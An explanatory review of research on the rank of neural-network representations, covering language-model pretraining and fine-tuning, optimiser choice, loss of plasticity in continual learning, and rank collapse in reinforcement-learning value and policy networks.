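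Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks rank through this stage in two families of open models, OLMo (1 to 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). The developers of both families had published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

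They ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, so each row of the representation matrix belongs to a different text. They call their measure RankMe but compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which makes it the entropy rank of the squared singular values ("entropy rank" from here on).

The entropy rank first collapsed while the learning rate was still ramping up. After 1,000 steps, or 5 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model answered prompts by repeating a word or phrase, which is typical of this phase. In the second phase, rank grew two- to threefold. In the third, it fell again as variance concentrated along the strongest directions. The loss fell almost without interruption throughout, with no sign of these changes in rank. By step 920,000, after about 3.9 trillion tokens,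 the same model wrote coherent stories. Its rank had also begun to rise and fall again late in training, so there may be more than three phases.

Li and colleagues found the same order with other text collections, different numbers of texts and different text lengths. They also found it in intermediate layers, though ranks from those layers need careful interpretation. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured Qwen3-0.6B, an undamaged model with 1,024 units per layer. One direction held 99.5% of the variance in a middle layer, where the entropy rank was 1.06 but the effective rank was 120. Scaling every token's vector to the same length raised the entropy rank to 309. In the last layer, the entropy rank was about 193 with or without this scaling.

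### Why would rank rise and then fall?

The first fall and the rise resemble the earlier two-direction example, where a strong direction grew first and a weak one caught up. The second fall needs another explanation, which Li's group looked for in a small model with linear features and a linear output layer, trained with cross-entropy.

Let $F$ hold the features, with one row per example, and let $W$ hold the output weights. Let $A$ be the table of errors: the predicted probability of each class, minus 1 for the correct class. With small steps, gradient descent gives

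$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -\eta A W^{\top}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta F^{\top} A$$

If the two matrices start out balanced, they keep equal singular values, and each one follows

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i, \qquad g_i = -u_i^{\top} A v_i$$

Here $u_i$ is direction $i$'s pattern across examples, and $v_i$ is its pattern across classes. The factor $g_i$ is large when these patterns match the remaining errors. Common tokens contribute many rows of errors, so the directions that separate them grow first.

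In the simulation, the common classes separated during the first phase. The features then spread out as predictions for those classes became more confident, and the rank rose. Rare classes separated last and had to share directions already in use, because there were fewer dimensions than classes. The strongest direction grew fastest during this phase, and the rank fell.

Li's group then removed the conditions one at a time. The final fall in rank disappeared when all classes were equally common. It also disappeared with four classes and three feature dimensions, which is as many as four classes need. When squared error replaced cross-entropy, the rank rose and then levelled off. The first two conditions hold in real language models, where some tokens are far more common than others and vocabularies are much larger than layers. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a layer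 width of 768 units.

The second fall in rank requires a larger $g_i$ for the strongest direction. This holds in the simulation but doesn't follow from the theorems. If $g_i$ were the same for every direction, the growth equation would increase all the singular values by the same percentage, and the rank would not change. The model also assumes that training on one text leaves the predictions for all other texts unchanged. It is good evidence that the loss and the word frequencies could produce the phases, but it doesn't show that they do in a transformer.

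### What the models learn in each phase

Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' predictions with those of a lookup method to see when the models were memorising short phrases. The method finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token from what followed that run. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 72% of these runs were at most four tokens long. Agreement with the lookup method rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

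Accuracy on TriviaQA jumped at about the time agreement peaked, so most of the improvement came during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose through both phases. Li's group concludes that the model learns short phrases during the expansion and learns to use longer context during the compression.

The correlation between entropy rank and SciQ accuracy across each model's checkpoints ranged from −0.62 to −0.89. These correlations are strong, but any quantity that falls late in training while accuracy rises will correlate negatively with accuracy. SciQ accuracy also rose while rank was expanding, so the negative relation can't hold for the whole run. The very small p-values overstate the evidence, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. Wang counts a whole training run as one observation for this reason, and by that standard Li's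 table has six observations. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

One experiment altered the representations of fully trained models. Keeping only the ten strongest directions reduced SciQ accuracy to between 16% and 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Removing those ten directions instead changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The fall in entropy rank during the third phase may therefore reflect only the growth of a few strong directions that are barely needed for this task.

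### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful. Li's group measured how rank changed during this further training in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. The training had three stages.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions with model answers | Rises |
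| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of answers, one preferred | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Problems whose answers a program can check | Falls |

The group points out that the DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a network to separate a positive example from a negative one and tends to raise rank in image models. (*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* concerns something else, the rank of the weight changes. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) reports that their median effective rank dipped from 43.6 to 41.5 and then partly recovered.)

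Li and colleagues tested robustness by fine-tuning checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on one set of conversations, Anthropic-HH, and evaluating them on another, AlpacaFarm. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on Anthropic-HH, but their loss on AlpacaFarm levelled off or rose slightly. The group also compared each fine-tuned model with the same checkpoint fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm. The Anthropic-HH model's win rate fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining got longer. The base model's rank rose over the same period, which the group takes as a sign that high-rank, heavily trained models are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data.

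This evidence is weak because pretraining length and rank changed together, so either could have lowered the win rate. Anthropic-HH models made from late checkpoints were also about as good as the one made from the final checkpoint, so the win rate may have fallen partly because the twin models they were compared with got better.

Reinforcement learning reduced the variety of solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 steps solved more problems than the starting model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This reversal can happen when one model never solves half the problems and solves each of the others in 50% of attempts, while another solves every problem in 2% of attempts. With 16 attempts, the first would solve 50% of the problems and the second about 28%. With 256 attempts, the figures would be 50% and 99%. The trained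 model seems to have moved towards the first pattern as its rank fell, but nobody tested whether changing the rank alone affects variety.

### Damage can raise or lower rank

Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B in several ways, some of them deliberately harmful, and measured rank on a fixed set of held-out instruction texts. All versions shared the same first 300 steps of normal fine-tuning, then continued for 600 more. The ranges cover three runs.

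| Fine-tuning | Held-out loss | Effective rank | Effective rank, means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.53–2.55 | 755–756 | 813 |
| Learning rate 15 times higher | 3.14–3.33 | 752–769 | 797–810 |
| Eight examples repeated | 3.95–4.60 | 849–862 | 878–887 |
| Mathematics problems, learning rate 8 times higher | 2.97–2.99 | 768–770 | 817 |

The most damaged models had the highest rank. In separate runs of 1,000 steps, training repeatedly on the same eight examples nearly doubled the entropy rank, from 175 to 329. When the learning rate was too high, rank rose or fell depending on whether Wang had subtracted the means. The model trained on mathematics got better at mathematics but worse at following general instructions, and its rank rose slightly.

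Normal fine-tuning also lowered the entropy rank, from about 192 in the original model to 175, whereas Li's group saw a rise. Wang used every token of instruction texts and Li's group used the last token of web texts, which may explain the difference. Either way, supervised fine-tuning doesn't always raise rank.

Rank can also fall sharply when a model forgets what it learned earlier. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a language model was trained to predict time series, such as sensor readings. Its rank on text inputs dropped from about 165 to 25, and its predictions of text got much worse. On time series, its rank fell only moderately, and in the middle layers it rose.

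Wang also tested rank as an alarm, using a detector that tracked five measures for movement in either direction. It flagged all nine harmful runs within 60 steps, but only one of them before held-out loss did. It also raised false alarms in all three normal runs. Held-out loss is a simpler and better alarm for a language model, since it needs no labels.

### The optimiser changes the rank

Most language models have been trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. A newer optimiser, Muon, computes the update to each weight matrix as a whole and sets all its nonzero singular values to one. Weak directions then get steps as large as strong ones do, which should counteract the unequal growth that leads to low rank.

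In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with each optimiser. The entropy rank, averaged over 12 layers, was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that weights also had a higher stable rank when trained with Muon (115) than with AdamW (66).

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, compared how much of a wider layer is used under different optimisers. They varied the width of the feed-forward layers in a small GPT-style model and fitted a power law relating the participation ratio to width. The exponent was 0.29 for AdamW and 0.82 for Muon. By these fits, making a layer eight times as wide multiplies its participation ratio by about 1.8 with AdamW and 5.5 with Muon. With longer training, AdamW matched the loss of some versions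 of Dion, a relative of Muon, but the singular values remained clearly different, so models that predict text equally well can have very different ranks.

### Can these models still learn?

The most direct test would be to measure how quickly checkpoints from each phase of pretraining learn something unfamiliar, such as a new language. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

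Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested learning but did not measure the rank of the representations. All their models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese as they cycled through eight other languages. Larger models held out longer. The number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline began followed roughly

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. For a billion parameters, this predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The three smallest models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task aren't necessary. Growing weights, dormant units and abnormal attention patterns each accompanied the decline in some models but not in others.

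The prediction roughly agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which models with a billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning once pretraining passed 2 trillion tokens. *FIRE* (2026) likewise found that longer pretraining left a model with a higher loss after a second round of training. A model reset to random weights did even worse, so the pretrained model had lost plasticity relative to its own earlier checkpoints but not relative to a fresh network.

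Ruan's group measured both rank and later learning. They fine-tuned the GPT-2 models with Adam on three sets of instructions, and the models pretrained with Muon reached a lower loss on all three. This fits the idea that high rank helps later learning, but the group had matched the amount of pretraining rather than the final pretraining loss, so the Muon models may have started out better. Their results for image transformers fit the idea less well, because plain SGD gave a higher average rank than Adam (3.4 against 1.9), but features learned with Adam transferred better to new tasks.

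*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports another result that would be unexpected if low rank were harmful. Stronger weight decay in pretraining lowered the rank of the models' attention matrices and made the models better at learning from fine-tuning, sometimes even when it had worsened their pretraining loss. The experiments varied only weight decay, so they show that it caused the improvement, but not whether the lower rank contributed. The rank result also concerns attention matrices, not hidden representations.

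## What happens to rank when a network learns one task after another?

When an image classifier is trained on a long series of tasks, the rank of its representations usually falls, and so does its ability to learn the next task. Dead units, near-identical units and large weights also usually become more common. There is more evidence for image classifiers than for language models, because small classifiers need little enough compute to be trained on hundreds or thousands of tasks. The evidence also includes several cases where rank and the ability to learn don't change together.

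### Tasks that stay equally hard

Dohare and colleagues designed a benchmark, Continual ImageNet, in which each task is to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 classes give about half a million possible pairs. The researchers trained a convolutional network on 1,200 small images from one pair for 250 passes, tested it on 200 new ones, and then moved on to another pair. Between tasks, they kept all the weights except those of the two output units, which they reset. By design, later pairs are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a lasting fall in accuracy means that the network has become worse at learning.

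On the early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had fallen far at every step size, to about the level of a linear classifier or lower. The linear classifier is a stable baseline because all its weights are in the output layer, which is reset for every task. The accuracy curves are averages over 30 runs. Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 passes per task and without resetting the output units, and networks trained the ordinary way also lost plasticity.

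Dohare's group also tracked rank on a second benchmark, Online Permuted MNIST. For each task, they applied the same random pixel shuffle to all 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A fully connected network doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours, so every shuffle is equally hard for a newly initialised one. The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 units and trained on each image once per task. Its score was the share of images it classified correctly during training, which depends on how fast it learns. Over 800 tasks, it took 48 million gradient steps.

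Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. The effective rank, averaged over the network, also fell, while the average size of the weights grew. At a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. These figures describe the network at the start of each task, before training on it.

They also say that a first-layer unit never recovers once it has died, because pixel values are never negative, but this is certain only if none of its weights is positive. For example, a unit with weights of 1 and −2 on two pixels and no bias outputs zero whenever the second pixel is at least half as bright as the first. A new shuffle that swaps the two pixels can make it active again.

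The decline occurred across network widths and rates of task change. In runs of 150 tasks with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units per layer, narrower networks lost more plasticity, but even the widest lost some. The group also varied how often the shuffle changed, from every 10,000 images to every million, while keeping the total at 48 million images. Accuracy fell across tasks even at the slowest rate, when the run had only 48 tasks.

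The learning rate matters more. In their version of the benchmark, Prakash and colleagues fixed it at 0.01 to make the loss of plasticity easier to see, because smaller rates gave only marginal differences in performance. The size of the decline in such experiments therefore depends partly on the learning rate the researchers choose.

Dead ReLU units can't be the whole explanation either. Dohare and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of five units on a regression problem whose inputs drift slowly, using six activation functions. The error eventually rose with all six. It reached the level of a linear model with ReLU and with tanh, an S-shaped function, but rose less with ELU, a smoother variant of ReLU. Tanh units don't die as ReLU units do, although they can get stuck near their highest or lowest output, where the gradient is also close to zero.

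### When the task itself gets harder

In the third benchmark, class-incremental CIFAR-100, an 18-layer ResNet first learns five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. It keeps training on the old classes along with the new ones, so forgetting has little effect. Choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among five, so accuracy would fall even in a perfectly plastic network. This benchmark therefore needs a different comparison.

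Dohare's group therefore compared this network at every stage with one that started from fresh random weights and trained on the same classes. Both had the same design and made 200 passes through the same images, so the growing difficulty affected them equally, and the remaining difference must come from the starting weights. Earlier training can provide useful features, but it can also do harm, and the comparison shows only which effect is larger.

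The incrementally trained network was more accurate than the retrained network up to 40 classes but then fell behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5 percentage points lower. The group compares this gap to the accuracy lost by removing batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of activations. The base system already used batch normalisation, weight decay and a learning rate that was reset to its starting value for each new set of classes, so these standard practices didn't prevent the decline.

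The final accuracy on a class was unrelated to when the class had arrived, so the problem was not simply that the network learned the late classes badly. The score is accuracy on test images, so it would also be lower for a network that still fitted its training images well but generalised worse. Dohare and colleagues think their results mostly reflect a lost ability to fit new data, and say it is unclear whether this has a different cause from a lost ability to generalise.

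As the network fell behind, the threshold rank of its last hidden layer dropped, and the share of units active on less than 1% of images rose quickly. The growing number of classes should, if anything, have raised the rank, because under full neural collapse the layer would use 4 directions at the beginning of this benchmark and 99 at the end.

Prakash and colleagues ran a similar version of the benchmark and found that the number of dead units fell over time. They give two reasons, both related to the number of classes. Early on, the network has only five classes to predict and overfits to them, which produces many dead units. Later, the measurement uses a larger and more varied set of images, so at least one of them is more likely to activate any given unit.

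The second reason is partly how a dead unit is defined. Suppose a unit responds to one image in 1,000. It has a 61% chance of responding to none of the images in a sample of 500, but a 14% chance in a sample of 2,000, so the same unit will often count as dead in the small sample and alive in the large one. Under Dohare's 1% rule, it would usually count as inactive in both. The two groups' opposite trends may therefore be compatible, although Prakash and colleagues also left out the random image transformations and the learning-rate schedule.

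To solve this, they measured dead units and effective rank in a network that restarts with every new set of classes. More dead units than in the restarted network would suggest a loss of plasticity, whether the number rises or falls over time. The rank of the Hessian posed a similar problem. Half the classes are new at the second stage, but only 5 of the 100 are new at the last, so the measurement mostly describes a network that has already finished learning. The link between Hessian rank and accuracy was clearer in the first ten stages alone.

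### Other architectures

In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of network on the same sequence of tasks. They divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, into 40 tasks of five classes each. They trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a six-layer vision transformer for 500 steps per task, each with five random seeds.

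As training accuracy fell, dead or duplicate units became more common and effective rank declined. The mix of symptoms depended on the architecture. Accuracy was measured on the training data, so this result concerns trainability, not generalisation. The group also proves a broader version of the earlier result that duplicate and dead units stay that way under SGD, so these symptoms may help cause the loss of trainability.

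Under this definition, two units count as duplicates if the cosine similarity between their activations, computed without subtracting the means, is above 0.95. Two unrelated units would therefore count as duplicates if each one's average activation were more than about 4.4 times its standard deviation. Typical ReLU units vary much more than that relative to their average, but a layer with many units that are always on could appear to be full of duplicates.

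In a separate test on a drifting regression problem, Joudaki and colleagues found more duplicates in wider networks and suggest that scale might make the symptoms worse. But on Online Permuted MNIST, wider networks lost less plasticity. The tasks differ, so these results don't directly contradict each other, and a wide network may be able to stay plastic despite many duplicates if enough distinct units remain.

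The evidence on normalisation is also mixed. In the Tiny ImageNet experiments, it generally kept effective rank higher and limited dead and duplicate units. Dohare and colleagues' network, which used a variant that works with one image at a time, at first had fewer dead units, higher effective rank and better accuracy than one without normalisation, but in later tasks it was worse on all three. The Tiny ImageNet sequence lasted 20,000 steps and their shuffled-digit sequence lasted 48 million, so a benefit seen in the shorter experiment might not last.

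Sun and colleagues ran the longest test on vision transformers, training a standard 12-block model on 200 five-class tasks from CIFAR-100. Its average accuracy was 59.0%, which they report as 14.9% below that of a model restarted for every task. Each of the 100 classes appeared about ten times on average, so the continuing model could have benefited from earlier practice, but it still did worse. The score averages over all tasks, so it probably understates how far accuracy had fallen by the end.

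The deeper blocks, where effective rank shrank fastest, also had the fastest-growing weights. Within blocks, the feed-forward layers had lower effective rank and faster weight growth than the attention layers. Freezing the first 11 blocks and training only the last one gave better accuracy than training the whole model. This suggests that continuing to update the first 11 blocks lowered accuracy, but it doesn't separate the effect of rank loss from that of weight growth, because freezing stops both.

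### Does low rank go with forgetting?

*Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) relates effective rank to the forgetting of earlier tasks. In one experiment, a fully connected network learned five pairs of digits in turn. Under plain SGD, the effective rank of its last hidden layer rose at first, then fell from about 45 at the second task to about 12 at the fourth, while forgetting increased sharply. With replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into each batch, the rank kept rising and the network forgot almost nothing.

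A ResNet-18 learning CIFAR-100 as 20 successive tasks showed a similar pattern. Under plain SGD, its average accuracy on all classes seen so far was about 20% in the later tasks, and its effective rank fell to almost nothing. With replay, accuracy stayed near 80% and effective rank stayed high.

The number of classes in each batch could explain much of the link between rank and memory. A network that trains on one pair of digits needs only one direction to separate them, and nothing in the loss preserves other directions. With replay, it has to separate up to ten digits, which can take nine directions. Replay would then raise both rank and memory by changing the training data, even if neither affected the other.

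Two cases don't fit the general pattern. A network combining convolutions with a gated memory had low effective rank under every training method, but forgot very little with replay. Zhu and Jin attribute its low rank to the gates compressing the representation, so they compare each design's rank with its own peak. A fully connected network trained to match the outputs of a frozen earlier copy of itself kept a roughly level rank, but suddenly forgot a good deal at the fifth task.

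Zhu and Jin conclude that collapse drives forgetting, but their data don't support so strong a claim because they never changed the rank while holding the training data and method fixed. They also didn't compare their networks with a newly initialized network on each new task, so the experiments provide little evidence about plasticity.

### Why the symptoms move together

Dohare and colleagues point out that with plain SGD, only the learner's weights change from one task to the next. Rank, dead units and duplicates all depend on those weights, so moving the weights far from their starting values can change all three at once.

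Some of the overlap is automatic, since dead units and exact copies of other units both lower the highest rank a layer can have. Growing weights lower effective rank only if they strengthen some directions more than others.

Poor learning could also cause low rank. A network that learns its latest task badly may form few new features and so begin the next task with a lower rank. The published curves mostly show rank and accuracy drifting slowly together over many tasks, so it is hard to tell which began to change first. Even a clear order wouldn't show that one change caused the other, because something else could cause both and affect rank sooner.

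Comparing training methods is more informative, because it shows whether the symptoms still match the damage when the method changes. Dohare and colleagues compared methods on Online Permuted MNIST, using the same network and a step size of 0.003. The table compares each method with plain SGD. Dropout turns off randomly chosen units during training, the L2 penalty acts as weight decay, and Shrink and Perturb combines weight decay with random noise.

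| Method | Loss of plasticity | Dead units | Weight size | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Much greater | Rise early to about 60% | Similar | Large early drop |
| Dropout | Greater | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| L2 penalty | Smaller | Keep increasing | Stops growing | Lower |
| Shrink and Perturb | Almost none | Fewer, but still many | Stops growing | Lower |

No single measure in the table ranks the methods by how well they performed. Effective rank was low both with Adam, which did worst, and with Shrink and Perturb, which did best. Weight size separates the two successful methods from the others, but it can't explain why Adam did much worse than plain SGD, since their weights were about equally large. The number of dead units is consistent with the results for Adam and for Shrink and Perturb, but not for the L2 penalty, which succeeded even though the number kept increasing.

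Dropout is the hardest case to explain, because the network lost more plasticity than under plain SGD even though all three measures were about the same. Dohare and colleagues take this as a sign that plasticity loss has other causes that none of the measures captures.

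## Why does rank collapse in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a network often learns partly from its own predictions, so its rank can fall in a way that has no counterpart in image classification. An agent, such as a program playing an Atari game, sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward. Many agents contain a value network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. Observing that total means waiting for the game to play out, and the result varies a lot from one game to the next. Most methods therefore use bootstrapping, which trains the network towards

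$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor such as 0.99, and $\bar{Q}$ is an older copy of the same network. If rewards are at most 1 and values are around 10, at least nine tenths of each target comes from the network itself.

### Value networks with few active directions

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), the standard value networks for Atari, on recordings of earlier play and measured their rank as they trained. In this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, the data are fixed and the agent never acts during training. After an initial period of learning, the threshold rank of the last hidden layer fell, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. The fall generally began around when the agent's score peaked.

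A threshold rank of 50 means that the singular values of the other 462 directions add up to at most 1% of the total. Those values need not have shrunk, because the threshold rank also falls when the largest values grow. In the earlier example of a layer with one singular value of 1,000 and 511 of 1, the threshold rank drops from 497 to 1 if the largest value grows to 100,000.

When a DQN plays and learns at the same time, it normally makes one gradient update for every four steps of play. Making more updates per step, to learn more from the same experience, made the rank fall earlier and further, and scores got worse. The larger total number of updates doesn't fully explain the drop in rank, because after equal numbers of updates, the networks that made more updates per step still had lower rank in four of five games.

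The pattern was different for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces at a robot's joints. On three simpler simulated robots, rank rose and performance was good even with many updates per step. On a more complex four-legged robot, more updates lowered both rank and performance.

### What the controls rule out

To find the cause, Kumar's group changed one part of the training at a time. Some tests used a gridworld, an environment so small that a computer can calculate the exact value of every action. In the table below, a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

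| Change to the training | What happened to rank | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as much recorded play | Still collapsed | Too little data |
| An algorithm that keeps the agent close to the recorded play | Still collapsed | Mismatch between the data and the agent's choices |
| Bootstrapped values of one fixed policy | Still collapsed | A changing policy |
| Monte Carlo returns instead of bootstrapped targets | Rose, then levelled off | The network, the data or their repeated use |
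| Exact optimal values (gridworld) | Stayed much higher | Gradient descent on values in general |
| Exact values of a changing policy (gridworld) | No significant fall | Moving targets |
| Fresh random weights in every round (gridworld) | Still collapsed | Damage that builds up in the weights |

Monte Carlo returns are the totals of the rewards that followed each action in the recordings. They also contain more random variation than bootstrapped targets, and the rank might stay high because fitting this variation takes extra directions. The gridworld tests are some evidence against this explanation, because exact values contain no such noise and also kept the rank high.

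The test with fresh weights distinguishes this collapse from the one in continual image classification. Each round of training computed new targets and then fitted the network to them. The rank collapsed even when every round started with new weights, so that only the targets connected one round to the next. In the image experiments, the damage passed from task to task through the weights, and resetting them removed it.

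### How bootstrapping could compound a low-rank bias

Kumar and colleagues attribute these results to gradient descent, which tends to produce low-rank features within each round of fitting, and to bootstrapping, which makes this effect accumulate across rounds.

For the first step, they treat the value network as a deep linear network with one output and apply the growth equation of Arora and colleagues to its features. The first $N-1$ of the network's $N$ layers produce the features, and each singular value $\sigma$ of the features grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/(N-1)}$ times the slope of the loss. More gradient steps within a round therefore widen the gap between large and small singular values.

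For the second step, they replace this tendency with an explicit penalty. They assume that round $k$ ends at the minimum of $E + \lambda s$, where $E$ is the error in fitting the targets, $s$ is the threshold rank of the features and $\lambda$ is the strength of the preference. In the simplest case there are no rewards, no discounting, and every state leads back to itself, so the targets are the network's own outputs from the previous round. Keeping the old weights would give zero error and a total of $\lambda s_{k-1}$. The minimum can't be higher than that, so

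$$E_k + \lambda s_k \le \lambda s_{k-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_k \le s_{k-1} - \frac{E_k}{\lambda}$$

Suppose the rank is 100 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the best solution has an error of 0.5, its rank is at most 95. The next round's targets then come from this lower-rank network, so they cannot restore the lost directions, and later rounds can only remove more.

Real rewards and real transitions between states can restore some rank. If they add at most $c_k$ to the rank in round $k$, the bound becomes $s_k \le s_{k-1} + c_k - E_k/\lambda$. Kumar's group proves that $c_k$ is zero once the targets are close enough to the network's current predictions, which happens when the network has nearly reached the correct values. The theory predicts that rank falls when learning is almost complete. This fits the Atari results, where rank began to fall near the peak score.

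The proof assumes a linear network with at least three layers, infinitely small gradient steps, and weight matrices that stay balanced in all layers but the last. It also assumes that the policy and the dataset are fixed, the inputs have high rank, and the network can represent every set of targets exactly.

The penalty is harder to accept than any of these conditions. Kumar's group says that the true form of gradient descent's preference is unknown, and putting threshold rank into the objective assumes much of what the theory sets out to explain. In the earlier example with two directions, the preference was temporary, and rank recovered as training continued. The penalty is most plausible when each round stops early, or when many different sets of features fit the targets equally well. (A second analysis, which treats the network as a kernel method, also gives a generally falling rank,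 though the rank can rise between some rounds.)

### Three phases of offline Q-learning

In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) concluded that bootstrapping alone can't explain the collapse. They used the same threshold rank but tested a much wider range of networks and training settings. Across that range, the link between rank and score largely disappeared.

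In DQNs with ReLU units, they identified three phases:

1. Rank collapses within a handful of gradient updates, sometimes to a single digit, and then slowly starts to rise. The agent learns simple behaviour that earns low scores.
2. Rank rises further and usually levels off, while the agent learns more complex behaviour and scores well.
3. Rank collapses again, often to 1, and the score often collapses with it.

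Language models also go through a fall, a rise and a second fall in rank, but their predictions keep improving during the second fall. In a DQN, the two falls seem to have different causes. Few units are dead during the first fall, and Gulcehre's group suggests that the network is learning simple functions before complicated ones. During the second fall many units are dead, which directly limits the rank.

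Not every network goes through all three phases. The group saw all three on the game Ms. Pac-Man, but the agent never left the first phase on Ice Hockey, where the recorded play was mostly random.

The learning rate determines how quickly a network moves through the phases. The group tried 12 rates between 0.00001 and 0.01. After a million updates, rank was highest at intermediate rates, because networks with lower rates were still in the first phase and those with higher rates had already reached the third. After 20 million updates, rank peaked at a lower learning rate than before. A low rank can therefore mean that a network has trained too little or too much.

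The group also estimated how much individual changes to a baseline affected the final rank. The baseline was a ReLU network trained with a learning rate of 0.0003 on all the recorded play from the game Asterix.

| Change | Average effect on final threshold rank |
|---|---|
| tanh units instead of ReLU | +67 ± 7 |
| Learning rate of 0.00003 | −54 ± 8 |
| New targets every 200 updates instead of 2,500 | −15 ± 8 |
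| The game Gravitar instead of Asterix | −9 ± 8 |
| 5% of the data | +5 ± 8 |

The activation function had the largest effect on rank. In a 3D navigation task, a network with memory kept its rank with tanh units, but its rank collapsed with ReLU units. Both versions used bootstrapping, so bootstrapping isn't sufficient for collapse.

The effect of computing new targets more often fits Kumar's theory, because doing so means more rounds of bootstrapping in the same number of updates. But the effect is much smaller than those of activation function and learning rate.

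The evidence on whether dataset size affects collapse is inconsistent. Averaged over many settings, the effect of using 5% of the data is indistinguishable from zero. But in separate training curves, networks trained on 5% of the data collapsed severely in both rank and score, and networks trained on more data collapsed less. An effect that appears in only some settings could be lost in the average. In Kumar's experiments, extra data did not prevent the collapse.

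Bootstrapping isn't necessary for collapse either. Gulcehre's group trained networks to imitate the recorded player, which is ordinary supervised learning. The networks kept their rank at the default settings, but at high learning rates many units died and rank collapsed. The same happened to DQNs at lower learning rates.

These findings are compatible with those of Kumar's group, which compared bootstrapped and Monte Carlo targets in the same network and found that bootstrapping made the difference. Gulcehre's group varied the network and found that bootstrapped targets do much less damage without ReLU. Bootstrapping may make destructive updates more likely, and ReLU may make the damage last by killing units. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the destructive errors come from actions missing from the recordings. The target formula takes the highest estimated value over all actions, including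 those for which the network has no data.

An experiment with two DQNs is consistent with this. Both trained on identical batches in the same order, but only one chose the actions. The other, passive network ended with a lower rank, which data reuse can't explain because both reused the data equally. A possible reason is that an active agent soon tries an action it has overvalued and sees the result, whereas a passive one can't correct its estimate this way.

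### Agents that learn a policy directly

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an actor, a network that outputs the probability of each action. It uses a separate value network, the critic, to help estimate which actions turned out better than expected. PPO collects a batch of experience and trains on it several times before collecting another. Kumar's argument about compounding doesn't directly apply to the actor, because the actor doesn't learn to reproduce its own earlier outputs.

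Actors nevertheless lose rank. Dohare and colleagues used PPO to teach a simulated ant to walk on a floor with constant friction. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most units had become dormant, and rank had fallen markedly. The training data changed even in this constant environment, because the ant met different situations as its way of moving changed.

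Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied PPO actors more broadly in *No Representation, No Trust*, measuring energy rank with a 99% threshold. Rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight experiments with simulated robots. More passes over each batch sped up the decline, much as extra updates did for DQNs. In Phoenix, the actor collapsed while the critic's rank was still high, so a collapsing critic can't have been the cause there.

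In the worst cases, every unit in the actor's last hidden layer was dead. Only the output layer's biases still affected the actor's output, and it gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state.

Dead ReLU units can't fully explain the collapse, because three of the seven declines occurred in networks with tanh units. The inputs could also explain some of the decline, since Moalla's group measured rank on each agent's current experience, and a failing agent may encounter fewer kinds of situation. But the group also tested how well copies of the actor could learn to match a randomly initialised network on a fixed set of inputs. Their ability to do this fell sharply around the time the rank collapsed, so the network itself had changed.

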